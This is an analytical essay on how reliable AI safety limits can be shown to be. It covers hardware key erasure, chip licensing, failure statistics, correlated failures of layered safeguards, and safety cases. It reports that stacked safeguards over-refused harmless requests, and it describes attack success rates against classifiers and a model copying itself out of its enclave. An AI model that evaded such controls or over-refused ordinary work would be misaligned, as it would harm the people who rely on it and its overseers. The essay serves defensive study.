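Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. A system at this level is meant to withstand a state's highest-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The March 2026 version of the standard is a preliminary draft that covers only measures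 that take years to prepare. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft puts the most valuable models in "weight enclaves", groups of machines with no connection to outside networks. Within them, it asks for several protections for keys and chips:

- Each AI chip has its own key store, which the host cannot read, and an identity key embedded during manufacture.
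- Chips run only signed code, support remote attestation and encrypt the data they send each other.
- Tamper protection covers the processing cores and memory where data is unencrypted, as well as the key store.
- Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and at least one must have the highest level of clearance.

Software can enforce the two-person rule by splitting the key. In a simple scheme, one person holds a random string of bits *A*, the other holds *B*, and

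*K* = *A* ⊕ *B*

where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. With *A* alone, all 2²⁵⁶ values of *K* remain equally likely, so half of the key is worth nothing. Nobody could release the key by mistake while working alone, and a thief would need to rob or bribe two people. The same rule could delay an emergency repair if one of them was ill. A module can instead require, for example, any three of five administrators, and IBM's 4770 has a mode that accepts administrative commands only with enough signatures.

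The draft doesn't require a weak link. When sensors detect tampering, the response "may include zeroization of sensitive data" (erasing it), but each organisation chooses its own mechanism. A company could follow this part of the draft with chips that raise an alarm without erasing the key.

Another of its measures is closer to Sandia's approach. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft lets each company set the limit. At an illustrative one million bits per second, copying the 140-gigabyte model would take about 13 days, and a model ten times as large would take more than four months. Designers can calculate this delay in advance. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the answers that have to leave the enclave.

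Encrypted links between buildings must pass through two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the data. This applies Sandia's independence principle to network equipment. The devices fail closed, and the draft lists how to provide backups for them as an open question.

Nearly all of these measures are meant to prevent theft and sabotage by people. Thiergart and colleagues say many of them would also hinder a model trying to copy itself out, but this version has no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

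### Chips that enforce limits

Some researchers want the AI chip itself to enforce limits, wherever it is and whoever owns it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", that checks how people use the chip. Tampering with the enclosure would erase both processors' secrets, including the key that signs reports about the chip's work. The chip could also blow many microscopic fuses in its circuits, permanently disabling itself. A blown fuse is a true weak link because no backup or software update can restore it.

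*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists rules that such chips might enforce, including caps on total training computation and dataset size. These rules limit how powerful a model people can train, but they would do little about a model that already has a dangerous ability and needs only modest computing power to use it.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a simpler proposal, offline licensing, as a way to enforce limits on chip exports. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, works only with a valid licence signed by a regulator, and the chip needs no internet connection. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets another, so this limit fails closed if the renewal system breaks down.

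However, an owner could save up licences. Someone with 12 unused monthly licences could run a chip for a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. The proposal would therefore make owners prove through attestation that they have used their old licences before they receive more. The chip must also block older firmware, or the owner could go back to a version that doesn't check for a licence.

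In 2024, NVIDIA's documentation implied that its H100 chip already had the most important security features for offline licensing, but it was unclear whether the chip's secure memory had room to record used licences. The sealed enclosures were much further from use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called them "conceptual hardware modules" in June 2025 and recommended pursuing licensing in parallel. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues said it was an open question whether AI chips that meet their requirements would be available in time. They warned that new security features take years to develop and that companies must approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

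A licence also can't block only the harmful uses of the hospital's chip. If it expires, every program on the chip stops, including the patient summaries. While it is valid, it allows any use of the model, including attacks on other hospitals.

### What the sensors can't detect

Key erasure cannot disable weights that are already public. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has a copy that works without the module, as does an employee who copied a closed model's weights before the developer encrypted them. Developers therefore have to put hardware protection in place before the first leak.

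The sensors measure voltage, temperature and damage to the enclosure, so their readings would be normal when a user asked for an attack program or when the hospital's garbled log file arrived. Key erasure protects against tampering with the machine, so the hospital would still need other safeguards against abnormal inputs and misuse.

Physical attacks on trusted hardware have succeeded before, so a developer should not assume any enclosure is impossible to open. NIST warns that meeting its standard is "not sufficient to ensure" that a module is secure, and describes the main goal as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. The standard covers sensitive but unclassified government information, and the weights of a leading AI model may be worth far more to an attacker than most of what these modules were built to protect.

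### A hot weekend in the server room

A module that erases its key too readily can disable a service that people depend on, and IBM's instructions show how easily this could happen. The 4770 must operate between 5°C and 40°C, and it is shipped in an insulated box with gel packs. Outside the specified temperatures, humidity or air pressure, its sensors may permanently disable it. IBM warns owners not to lay the 4765 on a metal surface, because a short circuit across the battery counts as tampering. The card erases its keys whether its sensors are triggered "by tampering or by accident".

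Suppose the cooling in the hospital's server room fails on a Saturday in August. By Sunday the module has erased *K*, and on Monday the doctors have no summaries of their patients' notes. The limit has failed safe for the flaw-finding ability, but it has harmed the people the model was there to help.

Thales, another manufacturer, uses a graded response to make such losses less likely. According to Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes*, one of its modules gives a warning above 75°C. Below −2°C or above 80°C, it registers a "soft tamper" and stays shut down until the temperature returns to normal. Below −40°C or above 88°C, it registers a "hard tamper". Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* lists abnormal temperature and voltage among the events after which the owner can regain access by restarting the module. But after three failed logins by the chief administrator, the owner has to restore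 the keys from a backup. Owners can also set the module to make its keys unusable after tampering.

A temporary shutdown is often enough for an accident, because the module releases no key while conditions are abnormal, but it is less suitable if the module is damaged. A warhead's capacitor has to fail permanently because the barrier around it may never recover from a fire, and a module with a hole in its case may likewise stay unprotected after conditions return to normal. A sensible design would shut down temporarily in mild heat and erase the key after anything that could have broken the seal.

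The hospital could also keep a second module with the same key in another building and require two people to put it into service. A false alarm would then disable the model for hours instead of permanently. But the backup gives a thief another target, and erasing the key in the first module would no longer be enough to disable the model for good.

### Who controls the switch

Someone who wants to disable a model could deliberately trigger its tamper response. A vandal, for example, could knock out the hospital's system by opening the module's case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This protects owners from hackers, and from a government that might want to destroy their chips from a distance.

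Licences give some of that power back, because a regulator can stop a chip by declining to renew its licence, without having to send a signal. In June 2026, the US government had to order Anthropic to restrict two models, and the company then decided how to comply. With licensed chips, the issuer could stop a foreign hospital's server without asking anyone, and so could a criminal who disabled the licensing office. A criminal who stole the office's signing key could keep banned chips running.

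The SL5 draft requires AI chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This keeps out tampered versions but lets the manufacturer, or a government with authority over it, change the rules that the chip enforces. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could install a back door that bypasses every other protection.

Sharing control would reduce the risk of abuse by one party. If five countries each held a signing key and a licence needed any three signatures, no single country could shut down a chip or keep one running. Three countries acting together could still do either. Requiring all five signatures would make it harder to keep a dangerous system running but would also let any one country switch off everyone's chips.

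## Can anyone show that an AI limit fails less than once in a million times?

For almost every limit described so far, no one can. A company can run enough tests to support that figure for ordinary use, but those tests don't cover the attacks and unforeseen accidents that the limit is meant for. Adding layers and multiplying their failure rates doesn't solve the problem, because AI safeguards tend to fail together. Sandia can't prove its own one-in-a-million figure by testing either, so it relies on an argument about how its parts work. AI developers can make a similar argument for a few of their limits.

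### Three million trials

Suppose a limit fails with probability *p* each time someone tests it. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below a target, a tester needs enough trials that a limit failing at the target rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through them all. This works out at

*n* ≈ ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

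or about 3 million trials for one in a million. If the limit fails once along the way, the tester needs about 4.7 million.

Testing cannot practically show that hardware meets even a much weaker standard than one failure in a million. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one safety subsystem fails less than once in a thousand times, and only under one set of conditions. Sandia therefore describes nuclear safety as "asserted" on the basis of sound design, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

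Software that runs continuously is even harder to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years. They make an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. An AI limit with a target failure rate per request comes close to this exception, since a trial takes seconds and thousands can run at once. A company that serves 10 million requests could probably run 3 million trials.

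Someone also has to judge the 3 million answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, gave an automated grader the same text twice, and in 4.7% of cases it changed its verdict on whether the safeguards had failed. Even a grader that wrongly reported a failure in only 0.1% of trials would produce 3,000 false reports for people to check.

Each change to the system also resets the count of clean trials to zero. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 to block a newly found technique, any earlier run of clean trials applied to a classifier no longer in use. Engineers have tried to avoid starting over by extrapolating from a program's history of repairs. Butler and Finelli used this method on a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to below 0.1% after a few repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach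 the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last flaw alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The most serious difficulty is drawing the trials from the conditions that matter. Three million ordinary requests would show only how the hospital's limit behaves on ordinary requests. Nobody can draw a fair sample of the garbled files, old machine code and careless retraining that the hospital will meet over the next ten years, because nobody has a list of them or knows how common each will be. Generating the tests by computer doesn't help much, because if 3 million test files all vary the same 100 kinds of damage, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. A record of no past failures has the same weakness. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the space shuttle's early successes to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot "is little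 comfort for the next".

When an attacker chooses the inputs, there is no fair sample to test on. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that looks for improbable text. It blocked every prompt from one kind of automated attack and none of the 100 prompts from another. Averaging the two results would give a failure rate of 50%, which is wrong for both attacks.

### When one cause defeats two layers

Sandia can multiply two one-in-a-thousand rates only if the two subsystems fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, a single event, or one type of event, defeats several parts. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) gives the example of a lightning strike that melts one part, shorts another and drives a third into an unsafe position. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* if the parts also fail in the same way, as when a maintenance worker follows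 a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open.

Reliability engineers describe the overlap with a number called the beta factor, β, which is the share of a part's failures that come from causes it has in common with the other parts. If two layers each fail with probability *p*, they both fail with a probability of about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the other covers coincidences. With *p* at one in a thousand and β at 5%, this gives

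0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 51 × 10⁻⁶

or 51 in a million. Almost all of that comes from the shared causes. The result is very sensitive to β:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

A third layer with the same weakness would hardly improve on 51 in a million, because the shared cause would make it fail too. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They prove that adding auditors with the same weakness cannot reduce the rate of missed faults below the rate of the shared cause.

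Showing that β is low enough takes as much testing as before. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of layer A's failures also defeat layer B, a tester needs about 3,000 failures of A, and B must hold in all of them. If A fails once in a thousand trials, collecting those failures takes about 3 million trials, as many as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at very low failure rates.

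### What AI safeguards have in common

Two AI safeguards can fail for many of the same reasons. They may have learned from the same examples or started from the same base model. Their developers may also have worked from the same list of dangerous subjects, so any subject missing from the list is a blind spot for both. At the hospital, the model's refusal training and the classifier's training may both have lacked forty-year-old pump code.

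Buying the second safeguard from another company may not make it independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the mistakes of many models on standard tests. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so better classifiers could be less independent.

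Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. They use a formula from survey sampling, in which *n* judges whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ has to be about 0.44. Adding more judges of the same sort would then never bring the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

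Software engineers had the same disappointment in 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed together far too often. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and obtained 48 programs good enough to test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest one containing them.

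Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average would have been less than one. A developer who multiplied the individual failure rates would have predicted a reduction of more than a thousandfold, when the actual reduction was about threefold.

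Alotaibi and Ahmed measured safeguards directly, by attacking a small model from 2023 through a stack of up to seven layers. One classifier did most of the work, so they also tested the other six without it. Each of the six let between 65% and 75% of attacks through on its own. The table compares three ways of estimating how many would get through all six:

| Method | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
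| Multiply the six separate rates | 14% |
| Count the harmful requests that got past every layer in separate tests | 47% |
| Attack the whole stack | 57% |

Multiplying is so inaccurate partly because most of these layers blocked almost nothing. The model without safeguards gave harmful answers to 74% of the attacks, so multiplying counts the model's own resistance six times. The 47% estimate avoids that mistake but is still too low. On a second model, which refused much more readily, the same method predicted 1.3%, and the real figure was 6.3%.

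Part of the overlap comes from the requests themselves, because some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered, whatever filter is in the way. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, 71% of the association between layers disappeared on the weaker model and 34% on the other. More varied filters would not reduce this part of the overlap, but making the model itself worse at the dangerous task might.

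Some causes of failure affect a whole company at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven AI safety methods against seven general types of failure, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many of them. One type is that a developer may be unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires. A company under that pressure might loosen its classifiers, account checks and monitoring in the same month. The analysis is theoretical, so it can suggest where to look for a common cause but can't supply a value for β.

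For the safeguards now in use, the best evidence of independence is that the mistakes of Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier are less alike than those of two separate classifiers. That is a good reason to pair them, but multiplying two one-in-a-thousand rates would be justified only if β were far below 0.1%. Nobody has published evidence that β is anywhere near that low for AI safeguards.

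### Can extra layers cause accidents?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, that redundancy can make a system more dangerous. Extra devices make the system more complicated, so its parts can interact in ways nobody planned. The devices can also hide each other's failures, and they make people overconfident. Weaver cites the book when discussing the early Cold War assumption that careful design and strict procedures were enough to keep such complicated weapons safe.

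Brewer describes two ways people undo the benefit of a backup. In *social shirking*, they take less care because they expect someone else to catch the mistake. A person who checks a colleague's work usually expects to find little wrong, and so makes far more errors than the colleague did. In *overcompensation*, people take bigger risks because they feel protected. A factory speeds up its production line after hiring more inspectors, or parents get careless with medicine in child-proof bottles. The hospital might do the same by giving its agent a login to the pump network because it has a monitor in place. If the monitor then failed, patients would be in more danger than if the hospital had never installed it.

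Alotaibi and Ahmed found an unplanned interaction of the kind that worried Sagan. They sent 100 harmless requests to each layer separately, and 60 were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that every layer had accepted on its own. Some layers change the prompt or the way the model answers it, which affects what the other layers receive. These errors were cautious, but they would still harm a hospital that needs its patient summaries.

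Sandia's engineers try to use as few safety features as they can and prefer passive ones, which addresses part of Sagan's argument. Brewer contrasts an air bag, which has to deploy to make a car safe, with a physical barrier, which protects without having to act. A barrier has fewer ways to interact with other parts, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A deleted module or a missing credential is a passive AI limit in this sense. Classifiers and monitors are active, so Sagan's objection applies more strongly to them.

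In 1968, Sandia set up a separate safety assessment department, which has its own funding and managers and reports directly to Sandia's executives. It can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety, from design to dismantlement. Its assessors have less reason to defend a weapon that is, in Brewer's words, "not your baby". This arrangement makes it easier to report bad news but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, as the long delay in refitting older bombs showed.

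AI audits are often less independent than this. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading them from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls and pays the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm would therefore get a poor grade if it used the developer's own model to read logs that the developer could have edited. In their calculations, a conventional internal audit found only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. That figure is only illustrative because it depends on assumed values, including that 90% of an AI auditor's misses share a cause with those of the system it checks.

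### Heat does not search for the weakest route

Suppose there are many routes by which a limit could fail. An accident takes route *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and the limit then fails with probability *fᵢ*. The chance of failure in an accident is an average over the routes:

Σ *qᵢ fᵢ*

An attacker who knows the system can choose the route with the highest *fᵢ*. If the limit fails on exactly one of a million equally likely routes, an accident defeats it once in a million times, but an attacker who finds that route can defeat it every time and tell others how.

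An attacker can also disable one layer and then work on the other, so both can fail together even if that would rarely happen by accident. Multiplying the failure probabilities of independent layers therefore gives the risk of both failing by accident, but not the risk from someone trying to defeat both.

Sandia and the Pentagon treat safety and security as separate problems. A Defense Department manual on nuclear weapon safety, DoD (1996), puts probabilistic risk assessment under safety assessments and gives weapon security and use control each their own chapter. Sandia calls its design principles for security "threat-independent", meaning they don't depend on predicting who will attack or how. Limiting an AI by not giving it a credential meets that standard, but a classifier trained on known attacks may miss new kinds.

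A failure probability can still be meaningful against an attacker if the defender supplies the randomness. A random 20-bit code has 1,048,576 possible values. If a lock permits one try and then stays shut, an attacker, however skilled, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. That figure covers only guessing, so it doesn't apply if the attacker steals the code or bypasses the lock.

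### Safety cases

Where nobody can measure a failure rate, engineers often write a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. For the hospital, the main claim might be that a garbled log file cannot make the agent install software on a pump. It would rest on three smaller ones:

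- The agent's computer holds no credential for the pump network. The evidence is a search of the computer and its account records.
- The pumps reject any update without that credential. The evidence is the manufacturer's design and a test on each model of pump.
- No other program will install an update because the agent asks it to. The evidence is a review of every program that the agent can contact.

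A critic can challenge each claim separately, and the hospital knows which one to recheck when something changes. For example, if the contractor connects a new scheduling program, the third claim needs rechecking.

Sandia looks for gaps in such an argument using a method Brewer calls the "inside out" approach. Engineers begin with the simplest set of parts that could cause harm and list every kind of energy that might set it off. They then add one part at a time, repeating the analysis, until they have covered the whole weapon. An AI developer could start with the model's weights alone and ask what someone could do with them, then add the server, the classifiers and the customer accounts in turn. This would show how much safety depends on each layer, and most of today's limits would look weak in the early steps.

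A safety case can support a claim about a particular system and use, but only as strongly as people can trust the argument. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that such claims are rarely certain and that much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement will remain important. The doubt can easily outweigh the number. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a limit fails once in a million times, and thinks that if the argument is wrong, the rate could be one in a thousand. The overall chance of failure is then

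0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 11 × 10⁻⁶

or 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on two decades of work on this problem. They recall that each kind of argument, whether from testing, redundancy or good engineering practice, ran into limits as the required reliability rose.

### A gate simple enough to be perfect

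Multiplication becomes valid again if one of the two layers is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a pair in which channel A is ordinary, complicated software and channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that engineers can plausibly call it perfect. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, explain, the probability that both fail is then at most

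P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

A perfect gate never fails, however difficult the input, so it can't fail when A does. The bound rests on the cautious assumption that an imperfect gate fails whenever A does.

For an AI system, A could be the model's refusals and B the gate, a few lines of software that keep private experts from running on a denied request. If the refusals fail one time in a thousand and reviewers estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that the gate has a flaw, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. This is the most promising way to reach such a figure for an AI limit, because a mathematical proof can cover every possible input to so few lines of code.

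The bound has conditions, though. The one-in-a-thousand figure for the gate is a degree of belief, and a proof can justify it only if the proof describes the real software and hardware. The failure rate for the refusals must also hold in the conditions that matter. If an attacker can get past them every time, P(A fails) rises to 1 and the bound weakens to one in a thousand. The gate also covers only the private experts, not what the rest of the model can do.

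### What an attack would cost

Developers can estimate how much money, time and skill a deliberate attacker would need to defeat a limit. A successful attack establishes a maximum. If someone has restored a filtered capability with about $50 of computing, anyone with the same materials can do it for about $50 or less. A failed attack doesn't establish a minimum, because the next team may know a better method.

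The classifier that provided most of the protection in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack let through 3% of attacks of one kind, but 19% of attacks of another kind that used one-thirtieth of the search budget. An estimate based on the first result would have greatly overstated the effort needed to get past the classifier.

Developers can calculate the minimum effort or time needed to defeat a limit only in special cases, and only for a stated method of attack. Guessing a random 256-bit key would take more computing power than any attacker could conceivably buy, and slowing the network link out of a secure building sets a minimum time for copying the weights through that link. For classifiers, refusals and tamper-resistant weights, testers can honestly report only who tried to defeat them, what access and tools they had, how long they spent and on what date. The hospital could use such a report to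 decide whether a limit would stop a bored teenager or a criminal gang, and when to ask for a new test.
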